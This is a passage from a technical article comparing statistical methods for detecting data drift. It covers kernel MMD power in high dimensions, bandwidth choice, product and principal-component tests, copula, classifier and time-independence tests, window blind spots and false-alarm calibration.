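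If the number of readings stays fixed while features are added, the test eventually detects only drift that changes the first two terms. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, proved this for the energy distance, a relative of the MMD that uses ordinary distances in place of a kernel. If half the features became more variable and the other half less, the energy distance would hardly change as long as the total variance stayed the same.

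Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, reached similar conclusions for permutation tests with the energy distance and with Gaussian and Laplace kernels. One of their simulations, which resembles the lamp with two switches, compares windows of 70 and 30 readings with 500 yes/no features. In one window all features are independent, and in the other they form groups of three in which the third records whether the first two match. According to their theory, these tests detect the difference no more often than they raise false alarms when nothing has changed. The simulations showed the same result, even when the groups covered practically all the features.

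### A simulation with 50 features

Yan and Zhang also tested a difference in third moments. Both windows had 50 independent features with mean 1 and variance 1, but the features were normal in one window and Poisson (counts of random events) in the other. Their third moments differ because the Poisson distribution is skewed and the normal is not. Window sizes ran from 50 to about 1,700 readings. Below p^1.5, about 350 here, the power stayed close to the false alarm rate, as predicted.

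Above that point the power rises slowly. For the Gaussian kernel at a 5% significance level, Yan and Zhang's formula gives a power of about 7% with 350 readings per window and 16% with 1,700. Reaching 80% would take roughly 7,000 readings.

A per-feature KS test detects this drift with about a fiftieth of the data the kernel test needs. The KS test ignores dependence between features, but that doesn't matter here because the drift is in the marginals. The two cumulative curves differ by up to 0.24 in every feature, which exceeds the Bonferroni threshold for 50 features once each window has about 140 readings.

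Zhu and Shao found the same reversal. They tried a version of the energy distance that adds up absolute differences feature by feature, so it detects only differences in the marginals. When the marginals differed but had the same means and variances, it was the only test they tried whose power grew with the number of drifted features. It also did best on two of three real data sets, with 10 to 60 readings per window. They recommend it as a first check on data with many features.

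Even a shift in the mean becomes harder to detect as features are added, if the new features don't shift too. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argued in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that comparisons across dimensions are fair only if adding features does not increase the overall difference between the distributions. Under that condition, the tests' power fell polynomially with dimension.

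*On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) derives a power formula for the linear-time statistic. By this formula, detecting a total shift of one standard deviation with 80% power at the 5% level requires about 540 readings per window with 10 features and about 50,000 with 1,000 features.

### When the theory applies

The expansion assumes that the squared bandwidth grows in proportion to p, as it does under the median heuristic, and that the features are only weakly dependent. Yan and Zhang's conditions allow correlations that fade between distant features, such as successive points in a time series. They rule out data in which all pairs of features are equally correlated, as when every sensor in a factory follows the same outside temperature.

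The kernel test regains power with enough data. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) proves, without assuming a specific model of the features, that the test can detect differences in covariance and higher-order differences when the dimension is moderate relative to the sample size. According to Yan and Zhang, this guarantee requires the sample size N to grow faster than p³ for third moments, where p is the dimension. That requirement is cautious, since their own results suggest that the test has some power once N grows as fast as p^1.5.

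Strong dependence between features can also help. A photograph of a rotating part may have 1,000 pixels, but if only the angle and the lighting vary, the images lie on a two-dimensional surface. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, showed that the test's power depends on the dimension of this surface. For smooth densities, the squared difference that the test can detect shrinks at least as fast as n^(−4/(d+8)), where n is the sample size and d is the dimension of the surface. By this formula, a hundred times as much data makes the squared difference about six times smaller when d = 2, but less than 2% smaller when d = 1,000.

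Their result allows for noise around the surface, but it requires a bandwidth that shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the median distance approaches a fixed value. The result also doesn't help with parity, because the readings there spread over half the corners of a d-dimensional cube rather than lying near such a surface.

### Smaller bandwidths, and several at once

A smaller bandwidth makes the kernel more curved over the range of distances in the data, which strengthens the later terms of the expansion. Yan and Zhang show that when only the covariances change, the signal-to-noise ratio of the Gaussian kernel is inversely proportional to σ². Halving σ therefore quadruples the ratio, as long as σ² remains proportional to p. They confirmed the direction of the effect in simulations with 800 features.

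For shifts in the mean, a smaller bandwidth doesn't help. Ramdas and colleagues proved that the power is the same for all bandwidths of order √p or larger, and noted that much smaller ones usually do worse. The table shows how sharp the conflict can be for the two faults with ten features. As before, it gives the number of readings per window at which the signal equals one standard deviation of noise.

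| Bandwidth σ | Parity of ten features | One stuck feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 40 |
| 2 | 810,000 | 11 |
| 4.5 (median heuristic) | 1.2 trillion | 9 |

At σ = 0.5 the kernel is close to 1 for identical readings and 0 for all others, so the test counts repeats. That works here because ten yes/no features have only 1,024 combinations. With 50 such features the test would need about 24 million readings per window, and continuous features almost never repeat exactly.

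Different kernels put the squared MMD on different scales, so its size doesn't show which kernel is best. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) therefore compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests.

An aggregated test uses several bandwidths, so there is no need to choose one. The simplest version runs one test per bandwidth and applies the Bonferroni correction. In a normal approximation, reaching 80% power with four bandwidths takes about 24% more readings than the best of the four would need alone, and with ten bandwidths about 37% more. That is a small increase for protection against a choice that can be wrong by a factor of billions. The aggregated test in the package MD2sample uses ten bandwidths, according to *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026).

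Adding more kernels does not always help. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared a statistic combining 20 kernels with statistics combining random subsets of five. They used Blob, a standard test problem in which both distributions form the same grid of clusters but the clusters differ in shape. Some subsets had more power than the full set. In another comparison, adding a strong kernel to the one already in use helped less than adding a somewhat weaker one, because the strong kernel largely duplicated the existing one. Adding a very different but weak kernel helped least.

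They address this by weighting the statistics by the inverse of their covariance matrix, so that two kernels that provide the same information are not counted twice. They report higher power than existing methods on several benchmarks.

### Learning the kernel from the data

DUAL also learns its kernels. It splits the data in two, tunes the kernels on the first part to maximize the combined statistic, and tests on the second. The split is essential because tuning and testing on the same readings would make pure noise look like a real difference.

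A deep kernel passes each reading through a neural network and compares the outputs. If the network learns which combinations of features have changed, the drift is large in those outputs. The simpler Mahalanobis kernel learns only how to weight and combine the features linearly.

Near the detection limit, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of readings, so using half the data for training halves the test's ratio. The learned kernel must be at least twice as good as the default to match the default tested on all the data. Training can also fail for the same reason as the test. If the starting kernel's signal is far below the noise, as with ten-feature parity at the median bandwidth, training mostly fits noise.

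A test's power also depends on how it uses the learned kernel. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales the MMD by the size of the mean embeddings. The rescaled MMD had higher average power than the plain MMD with all four kernels tested (Gaussian, Laplace, Mahalanobis and deep), each trained on half of the data.

### Reducing the dimension first

If 98 of 100 features only add noise, leaving them out is the most effective improvement, but it is hard to know which ones they are. Chakraborty and Zhang divide the features into small groups and build a new distance from the distances within each group. Their test can detect changes within any group, even when there are many features, and its computation time grows only linearly with the number of features. It can miss a change in the dependence between groups, so related features belong in the same group.

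Another option is to compute one MMD per group of features and use the largest. *Approximation Theorems for High-Dimensional Canonical U-Statistics* (2026) derives a threshold for this maximum that accounts for dependence between the groups. In a simulation with 20 strongly dependent features, 200 readings per window and a slight shift in one feature, this threshold gave a power of 0.31, compared with 0.19 for the Bonferroni correction. The difference was small for independent features. Each group in this simulation was a single feature, so the test compared only marginals. Detecting a change in correlation would require groups of at least two features.

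Testing every pair of features takes a lot of computation and still misses parity. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and with a Bonferroni correction, a permutation test needs about 100,000 shuffles per pair before its p-value can fall below the corrected threshold.

A third approach reduces the dimension after applying the kernel. *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) keeps only the leading components of the data in the kernel's feature space and chooses their number from the data. That number was usually small, and the power was close to 1 with samples of 5,000. This approach suits drifts that affect the main patterns in the data. With ten yes/no features and a Gaussian kernel, however, the product of all ten is the last of 1,023 components, so a method that keeps only the first few discards it.

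### Why no test can have power against everything

Each of these methods improves power against some drifts, but none can improve it against all. Gretton and colleagues' argument about windows without repeated readings shows why, and it also applies to yes/no features. Suppose there are 50 such features, and their roughly 10¹⁵ combinations are all equally likely in the reference window. The drift eliminates half the combinations, chosen at random, and leaves the others equally likely. Parity is one such drift, but almost all the others follow no simple rule.

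1. In a current window of 100,000 readings, the probability of any repeated combination is about 1 in 100,000.
2. If there are no repeats, the window is a random list of different combinations. Averaged over all the possible choices of half, such lists are exactly as likely as they would be without drift.
3. Averaged over these drifts, the power of any test can therefore exceed its false alarm rate by only about 0.001 percentage points.

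A test that multiplies all the features has full power against parity but almost none against most of the other drifts.

The usual remedy is to assume that the drift is smooth, meaning that the difference between the two densities does not vary too abruptly. The smallest difference a test can reliably detect then shrinks as n^(−2s/(4s+d)), where s is roughly the number of bounded derivatives the difference has. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) prove in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* that no test can beat this rate over the whole class of such differences, a limit known since the 1990s.

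With s = 2, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about 5 times as much data for one feature, 23 times as much for ten and 134 million times as much for 100. Kernel tests can reach the optimal rate, so no other test can improve the exponent for smooth differences in general.

English and colleagues' own test also reaches it, though their proof requires s to exceed three quarters of the number of features, or 75 for 100 features. A version that combines several noise scales can be used without knowing s in advance, but this is equivalent to losing about 40% of a sample of a million readings. In their experiments, the test matched or outperformed the leading kernel tests.

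The limit is less severe if the data have fewer intrinsic dimensions than features. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) derives rates that depend only on the intrinsic dimension for tests based on nearest neighbours and kernel regression. When that dimension is unknown, the paper proposes running one test for each possible value with a Bonferroni correction, which leaves the rate unchanged.

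## Detectors that look at features jointly

A simple test on the right combination of features can detect some changes in how features depend on each other with far less data than a kernel test. Someone who does not know the right combination can search for it among covariances or random projections, train a classifier to find it, or test whether the data depend on time at all.

### Products of features

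In the earlier example, the correlation between two standard normal features flips from +0.8 to −0.8. The mean of their product x₁·x₂ equals the correlation, so it falls by 1.6. The variance of the product is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64, so with 50 readings per window, the standard error of the difference in means is √(2 · 1.64/50) ≈ 0.256. A t-test on the product therefore gives a t-statistic of about 6 in absolute value.

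Both windows should be standardised with the reference means and standard deviations before the features are multiplied, because the ordinary variation of a feature with a large mean can otherwise hide the change in the product. If both standardised features later shift upwards by half a standard deviation, their average product rises by 0.25 even though their dependence is unchanged. An alarm from a product is therefore evidence of a change in dependence only if the per-feature tests raise no alarm.

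A hundred features make 4,950 pairs. One matrix multiplication computes all the average products, but the Bonferroni correction for testing every pair raises the threshold for t from about 2 to 4.7. With 50 readings per window, the correlation flip from +0.8 to −0.8 usually still produces a t above that threshold. A flip from +0.2 to −0.2 needs about 260 readings per window. For the stronger flip, the kernel test needed about 2,200 readings just for the signal to equal the noise.

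Pairwise products miss any drift that leaves all covariances unchanged, such as a change in parity or the cross that turns into a round cloud. Products of absolute values can detect the change from cross to cloud, because their average falls from 1 to 0.64. Reaching a t of 3 takes about 180 readings per window. Detecting a change in parity among three features requires triple products, and 100 features have 161,700 triples and 75 million groups of five. A better approach is to list the few relationships that ought to hold, such as the one between a lamp and its two switches, and test only those.

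### Covariances and principal components

A covariance monitor combines the evidence from all pairs of features by summing the squared differences between the entries of the two windows' covariance matrices. It gets a p-value by shuffling readings between the windows. This works better than separate tests when many pairs change slightly, and worse when one pair changes a lot.

Principal components reduce the number of comparisons. They are uncorrelated weighted sums of the features, ordered by variance. For two features with a correlation of +0.8, the components are (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with a variance of 1.8, and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with a variance of 0.2. When the correlation flips, the two variances swap. A KS test on each component then measures a gap of 0.24 between the cumulative curves, which exceeds the Bonferroni threshold when each window has about 75 readings.

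Many pipelines keep only the largest principal components, but changes in how features relate often show up in the smallest. Suppose the correlation between the standardized readings of two thermometers on the same pipe falls from 0.99 to 0.90. The variance of the larger component barely changes, from 1.99 to 1.90, while that of the smaller one rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10. A pipeline that keeps 99% of the variance discards the smaller component.

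Components fitted only to the reference window can also miss a new relationship between features. If the features were uncorrelated in that window, no direction has clearly more variance than the others, so the fitted components are arbitrary. Fitting the components to both windows together avoids this problem and keeps a permutation test valid.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* compares several tests on a case of this kind, in which 100 independent features become slightly correlated with one another. Each test was limited to about 100 million computing steps. The batched versions use the paired t-test on distances described earlier, with 100 rows per batch.

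| Test | Rows in current window | Drifts missed, correlation 0.05 | Drifts missed, correlation 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on each feature | 87,900 | 91% | 99% |
| MMD with permutations | 100 | 92% | 89% |
| MMD in batches | 10,000 | 63% | 3% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence in batches | 10,000 | 5% | 0% |

The divergence, which the study estimated from distances between neighbouring points, did best here but missed nearly all small shifts in the mean. The permutation test did badly mainly because the computing limit left it with 100 rows. (As printed, the set-up also moves every mean by a full standard deviation. The KS test could not have missed that, so the simulation must have left the means alone.)

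A much simpler test, a variance test on the sum of the features, would usually have found this drift with 20 readings per window. When 100 independent features, each with variance 1, develop a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the variance of their sum rises from 100 to 595. This sum is the first principal component of the pooled data.

### Monitoring the copula

A copula test looks only for changes in dependence. Huang and Song (2026), in *Detecting Copula Structural Changes*, developed one for economic and financial time series. It works on a whole stretch of data instead of two windows:

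1. Fit a model for the changing mean and variance of each series, and keep the standardised residuals.
2. Replace each residual with its rank, as a share u between 0 and 1.
3. Choose some functions of the ranks, and some functions of time that average zero over the period.
4. Multiply each function of the ranks by each function of time, and average over the data. If the copula is constant, all these averages are close to zero.
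5. Combine the averages into one statistic and compare it with a chi-squared threshold.

One possible function of the ranks is 12 · (u₁ − ½) · (u₂ − ½), whose average is Spearman's rank correlation. A simple function of time is √2 · cos(πτ), where τ runs from 0 to 1 over the period, which is positive in the first half and negative in the second. If the correlation flips from +0.8 to −0.8 halfway through, the product of the two functions averages about 0.71.

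With a fixed set of functions, the test detects only changes that affect those functions' averages. A test using only the product of ranks above would miss the cross turning into a cloud. Huang and Song also let the data determine how many functions to use, up to a limit that grows with the sample, and prove that this version detects any fixed change in the copula with enough data. Earlier tests with that property either needed many rounds of resampling or were slower to detect small changes. In Huang and Song's simulations, the new test had a particular advantage when the copula changed smoothly.

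As with other copula tests, an alarm can also come from a change in the marginals, here those of the residuals.

### Random projections

A projection turns each reading into one number, a weighted sum of its features, so that an ordinary one-dimensional test can compare the windows. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies this by showing that two joint distributions are identical if and only if all their projections are. A projected KS test draws a few dozen sets of random weights, runs a KS test on each projection and applies the Bonferroni correction. The sliced Wasserstein distance is the area between the two windows' cumulative curves, averaged over the projections. Both methods mostly involve sorting, so they run quickly on large windows.

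Projections can detect a change in parity. Before the rewiring, the three columns for the lamp and its switches add up to 3 a quarter of the time and to −1 otherwise. Afterwards, they add up to −3 a quarter of the time and to 1 otherwise. The KS statistic on the sum is 0.5, which exceeds the threshold with 15 readings per window. For parity among ten features, the statistic is still 0.25, so about 60 readings are enough, whereas the kernel test with the median bandwidth needed over a trillion. Equal weights are the best case, and random weights give a smaller statistic. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of the ten features would also reduce it by more than 90%.

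Random projections do less well when only a few features change. With 100 features, a typical weight is about 0.1, so when the correlation between two features flips from +0.8 to −0.8, the variance of a typical projection falls only from 1.016 to 0.984. Each window needs about 3,900 readings before that change is as large as one standard deviation of the noise, which is no better than the kernel test.

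Experiments have given mixed results on how well projections work. Pullu and colleagues detected every drift with them when comparing separate batches, but did less well when they slid a window of 5,000 rows along their public streams. In that setting, the projected KS test, with 32 projections, had only partial success in two of the four families of streams, while the kernel test found every change in three. Pullu and colleagues explain that mixing the columns weakens some of the signals. In the 2023 version of their survey, Hinder and colleagues also write that random projections do not perform well in practice.

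### Training a classifier to tell the windows apart

Instead of choosing combinations of features in advance, a classifier can learn them. The test has four steps:

1. Label every reference reading 0 and every current reading 1.
2. Train a classifier on part of the data to predict this label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is significantly above 50%.

A classifier can test for drift without true outcomes by learning to predict which window a reading came from, since its labels record only the window. With 100 held-out readings from each window, its accuracy without drift has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so the 5% threshold is about 56%.

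A classifier's accuracy cannot exceed ½ + V/2, where V is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For the flip from +0.8 to −0.8, the best rule checks whether both features are on the same side of their average, and it is right 80% of the time. For the flip from +0.2 to −0.2, it is right only 56.4% of the time, so with 200 held-out readings even this rule would trigger the alarm little more than half the time. A t-test on the product of the two features would detect the weaker flip about 80% of the time with the same readings, and it needs no training data. Accuracy records only whether each prediction is right and ignores how strongly a reading points to one window.

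The type of classifier determines which drift the detector misses. Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, and if the means in the two windows match, the best weights are all zero. *Precise Change Point Detection using Spectral Drift Detection* (Hinder, Artelt and colleagues, 2022) accordingly relates a detector with a linear classifier to the MMD with a linear kernel. Adding products of features to the inputs lets logistic regression detect changes in covariance.

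The survey by Hinder and colleagues shows how much the choice of classifier matters. They tested D3, a drift detector built on this principle. With logistic regression, its default, D3 performed at chance level on both data sets in which only the dependence between features changed (the normal features and the overlapping squares). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did well on the squares, where the drift is in the corners. A nearest-neighbour classifier did best on the normal features but worst on a simple shift.

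Trees can be poor at detecting such drift because they usually split on one feature at a time. If every marginal is unchanged, no first split separates the windows. A second split might, but only if the first happened to use one of the relevant features. This becomes less likely when there are many irrelevant features. In the survey, the random forest's performance on the normal features fell particularly steeply as noise features were added.

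A classifier takes more computation than a t-test because it must be trained for each comparison, but it can help explain an alarm. The readings it most confidently assigns to the new period are the most typical of that period, and its feature importances suggest which features to check.

### Testing whether the data depend on time

All these two-window tests require a decision about where one window ends and the next begins. A different approach gives each reading a time stamp and tests whether the data depend on it. Hinder and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is equivalent to looking for drift. If X is a reading and T its arrival time, there is no drift if and only if X and T are independent, which means that

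P(X in A and T in W) = P(X in A) · P(T in W)

for every set of readings A and every period W. The equation holds exactly when readings have the same distribution at almost all times. ("Almost" excludes changes so brief that no reading would ever come from them.) If T takes only two values, "reference" and "current", the independence test becomes an ordinary two-sample test.

Their detector, SWIDD (Single Window Independence Drift Detection), uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. This needs two kernel matrices, K_X for the similarity between readings and K_T for the similarity between their arrival times. The statistic is

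trace(K_X · H · K_T · H)

where H subtracts the row and column averages. It is large when readings that arrive close together are more alike than readings that arrive far apart. Shuffling the time stamps gives the p-value. For each new reading, SWIDD does the following:

1. Add the reading and its time stamp to the window.
2. If the window holds at least a minimum number of readings, test whether data and time are independent.
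3. If the test rejects independence, report drift, drop the oldest reading and test again. Stop when the test no longer rejects or the window is too small.

The published pseudocode orders the steps differently and drops a reading before each test. An exact implementation would remove each reading as soon as it arrived, so the window would never fill.

The method can detect drift that a comparison of two fixed windows misses. If a machine runs in state A, then B, then A again, and the boundary between the windows falls in the middle of B, both windows contain the same mixture. The same happens with a daily cycle when each window covers whole days. An independence test that uses the actual times can still find the pattern if the time kernel is narrow enough to distinguish morning from evening.

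Like the kernel two-sample test, this test has low power when a Gaussian kernel is used on many features, and it gives false alarms when successive readings resemble each other. It also cannot detect real drift, a change in P(Y|X), from the features alone. With true labels, a conditional version can detect real drift by testing whether Y depends on T once X is known.

SWIDD also retests after every reading, so the false alarm rate of a single test does not apply to the whole stream. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) offers HSIC-based tests that control false alarms however often the user checks. These test whether two measured variables are independent, so they could monitor two features that should remain unrelated. They cannot directly replace a test of data against time, because arrival time is not a random quantity measured at each step.

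Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2020) gave the method its current name in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*. The survey's implementation uses a fixed window size, so the time kernel and its shuffled versions are the same for every window and need computing only once.

### The 2019 benchmark

The original article compared SWIDD with four other detectors on two artificial streams. The boundary between two classes turns in the rotating hyperplane stream and jumps to a new position in the SEA stream. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

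| Detector | F1, hyperplane | F1, SEA | Seconds, hyperplane | Seconds, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIDD | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.59 | 3.61 |
| HDDDM | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| HDDDM with a kernel test | 1.00 | 0.22 | 5.74 | 19.87 |
| ADWIN (monitors a classifier's errors) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DDM (monitors a classifier's errors) | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These figures are averages of three runs, with no measure of spread, so they are mainly of historical interest. The kernel version of HDDDM came first on one stream and fourth on the other, so results from two streams are weak evidence for a general ranking. In the standard versions of both streams, P(X) stays fixed and only the labelling rule changes, so a detector could not score 1.00 from the inputs alone. The data must have included the labels.

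The survey's later test, with 500 runs per setting, is better evidence. DAWIDD came second on all three data sets when the drift was weak. Hinder and colleagues warn that, because DAWIDD is general, it usually needs more data than a specialised test to reach the same certainty.

### How the methods compare on real data

Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, compared detectors on seven public data sets with 3 to 64 features and windows of up to 500 readings. In some tests, the drifted windows contained 10% or 2% anomalies. In others, all the readings were normal, but the common types became more common. The table gives the average AUC over the data sets, with the lowest in brackets. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

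| Detector | 10% anomalies | 2% anomalies | Changed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel test | 0.99 (0.93) | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.98) |
| KS tests on principal components | 0.97 (0.92) | 0.57 | 0.97 (0.88) |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.97 (0.89) | 0.73 | 0.91 (0.66) |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 0.94 (0.88) | 0.60 | 0.96 (0.76) |

The kernel test was the most consistent, but both kinds of drift in the comparison changed the marginal distributions. The results therefore provide little evidence about drift that changes only the dependence between features, for which logistic regression would be a poor choice. The comparison did not include per-feature tests, which might have done well.

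Asadi's own method did best with 2% anomalies, averaging an AUC of 0.86. It models the reference data as bell-shaped clusters and counts the current readings that lie far from all of them. The usual limit of three standard deviations fails with many features, because a normal reading in 64 dimensions is typically about eight standard deviations from its cluster's centre. Asadi instead sets the limit so that about 1% of a cluster's own readings exceed it.

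This method is better at detecting relationships that break than relationships that form. With a single cluster, a correlation that flips from +0.8 to −0.8 raises the share of distant readings from 1% to about 31%. If two unrelated features acquire a correlation of 0.8, the share rises only to about 2.5%. On the three data sets where almost all readings stayed within the known clusters, the method also performed no better than chance when only the proportions changed.

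### Choosing a detector

If a predictive model is already running, its output can serve as a projection that reflects what matters for the task. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs a KS test on a classifier's scores and a kernel test on its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input inside the model. The kernel test can detect changes in the embeddings that leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

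With true labels, the error rate can be checked directly, but this check can also miss drift. Hinder and colleagues describe two classes that a straight line separates imperfectly. If one class moves along the line without crossing it, the error rate stays the same, although a retrained classifier could now separate the classes much better. A joint test detects the movement if the label is added as another column.

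Identifying which feature changed is harder with a joint detector. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) uses kernel two-sample tests after an alarm to determine which components changed. If every marginal is unchanged, no single feature is responsible, so the drift has to be attributed to a pair or larger group of features.

The sample sizes in the table below are rough guides based on the examples above. Weak drift needs more data.

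| Features | Readings per window | Labels or predictions | Need to name the feature? | First choice | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 50 to 500 | None | Yes | KS tests on features and t-tests on pairwise products | Parity; the cross turning into a cloud |
| Up to 20 | Over 500 | None | No | Gaussian kernel test with several bandwidths; a test against time if the drift may reverse | Weak or intricate changes |
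| About 100 | 50 to 500 | None | Yes | KS tests and pairwise products, with a Bonferroni correction | Small changes spread over many pairs |
| About 100 | 50 to 500 | None | No | All principal components of the pooled windows | A change in a single pair |
| About 100 | Over 10,000 | None | Partly | Classifier using trees or neighbours, with products as extra inputs | Patterns the classifier cannot learn |
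| Any number | Over 500 | Model predictions | No | KS test on the scores and kernel test on the embeddings | Changes in P(Y\|X) with P(X) fixed |
| Up to 20 | Over 500 | True labels in both windows | Partly | Error rate, plus a kernel test with the label as a column | Weak or intricate changes |

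## Choosing windows and alarm thresholds

A detector can miss drift even if its distance is zero only for identical distributions. Each window mixes readings from different times, so the detector compares two time-averaged distributions, which can stay the same while the stream changes constantly. A better kernel does not fix this because the averaging comes from the windows.

### Drift that repeats with the window

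Suppose a machine's temperature readings run 20, 20, 24, 24 and then repeat. Any four consecutive readings contain two 20s and two 24s, so a detector that compares the last four readings with the four before them always gets a distance of zero. With windows of two readings, it would sometimes compare 20, 20 with 24, 24, which share no values. Windows of eight or twelve readings fail in the same way as windows of four, because they also cover whole cycles.

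In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder and colleagues identify which drifts a detector would miss under each common choice of windows, even with unlimited data and a perfect distance measure. A drift goes undetected if and only if, for every pair of windows the detector compares, every possible set of readings has the same average probability in both windows. In the table, a is the length of the initial reference window and l is the length of the current window.

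| Windows | Drift that escapes |
|---|---|
| Two adjacent sliding windows, both of length l | Any pattern that repeats exactly every l readings |
| Fixed reference | Any pattern within the first a readings, followed by one that repeats every l readings and has the same average |
| Growing reference | Any pattern within the first a readings, followed by a constant distribution equal to their average |

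The detector still misses the cycle when the reference is fixed to the first four temperatures and the current window holds four. If the reference is the first six instead, 20 makes up two thirds of it but only half of each later window, so the detector can find the difference. A growing reference produces the same mismatch after six readings, but by 102 readings its share of 20s has fallen to 51%.

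On a finite stream, detectors that compare adjacent sliding windows can also miss a cycle whose swings grow by the same amount with each repetition. Detectors that compare whole batches, such as HDDDM, miss any pattern within a batch if the batch averages match.

Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on streams of 1,000 readings that switched between two distributions. They ran a permutation MMD test with a current window of 100 readings and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. The table gives the 10th to 90th percentile range over 500 runs. Every stream drifts, so the p-value should be close to zero.

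| Stream | Adjacent sliding windows | Fixed reference of 100 | Fixed reference of 150 | Growing reference, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 readings | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 100 readings, then constant | 0.00 | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Irregular for 100 readings, then repeats every 100 | 0.00 | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results matched the theory in 24 of the 25 combinations tested. The p-values for the hidden drifts are surprisingly high, since the smallest of many p-values from a stable stream would usually be lower. This is probably because these windows contain almost exactly equal shares of the two distributions, while the shares in shuffled windows vary.

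The same effect can be useful. Water companies can look for leaks by monitoring the pressure in their pipes, but pressure also changes with demand, which follows daily and weekly cycles. Hinder and colleagues compared adjacent windows of pressure data using a detector based on the MMD. With one-day windows, the detector flagged the weekends, while with week-long windows it mainly flagged the leak. But week-long windows would also miss a fault that recurs at the same time every week.

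Running two detectors with different window lengths reduces the blind spot. A pattern goes undetected by two pairs of adjacent sliding windows only if it repeats at both window lengths, and therefore at their greatest common divisor. With lengths of 100 and 170 readings, the blind spot contains only patterns that repeat every 10 readings. Tests of whether the data depend on time, such as DAWIDD, do not have this blind spot.

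The type of reference also determines how long a permanent change remains detectable. With adjacent sliding windows of 100 readings each, both contain only new data 200 readings after the change, and the statistic falls back to its noise level. With a fixed reference, the difference remains for as long as the change lasts.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, give an example in which the mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the data in the middle gives two windows with averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, which differ by only half the true change from start to end. They conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed", partly because nobody can verify most real drifts. An alarm is evidence only that two windows differ, but a monitor with the right threshold can test for that difference at a known false alarm rate.

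### Repeated checks

At a 5% level, 1,000 checks of a stable stream give about 50 false alarms. An hourly monitor makes 720 checks in 30 days, so keeping false alarms to an average of one a month requires a level of 1/720, or about 0.0014. A permutation test needs at least 719 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, and several thousand to estimate it well.

A fixed limit on the distance does not avoid this problem. Banks often use the population stability index, or PSI, which adds up (p − q) · ln(p/q) over the bins of a histogram, where p and q are a bin's shares in the two windows. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 is a small change and one above 0.25 requires action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these limits ignore the sample size. Without drift, the PSI averages about (b − 1) · (1/M + 1/N) for b bins and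 windows of M and N readings. With 10 bins, a large reference and 50 current readings, this average is about 0.18, which is already above the 0.10 limit.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on 14 features without drift, using a PSI limit of 0.2. With 50 rows a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 rows, it raised one on about 12 days, and with 300, on none. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction reduced the false alarms of the other tests, but the tables list identical results with and without it. Both sets of results probably used the stricter Bonferroni level, because the MMD test raised only 9 alarms in 1,500 checks, and a 5% level would give about 75.

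Overlapping windows make false alarms cluster. If a window of 100 readings advances by one reading at a time, consecutive checks share 99 readings. On a stable stream, the test statistic still exceeds a 5% threshold on about 50 of 1,000 checks, but mostly in a few long runs. The average wait for the first false alarm is therefore longer than 20 checks, and a Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 would be far too strict.

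Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, solve this by simulation:

1. From stable data, repeatedly draw a reference and a separate short stream, and slide the window along the stream.
2. Set the threshold for the first check so that the chosen share of simulated streams exceeds it.
3. Discard those streams, set the next threshold from the rest, and continue until the window has moved by almost its full length. The threshold then stays constant.

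In experiments, the method's average time to a false alarm was within about 1% of the target, while two earlier methods were typically off by 15% to 25%. On medical images with a target of 5,000 steps, the detector averaged 4,949 steps to a false alarm and 53 steps to detect a real change. The method assumes that successive readings are independent, but sensor readings rarely are.

### Readings that resemble their neighbours

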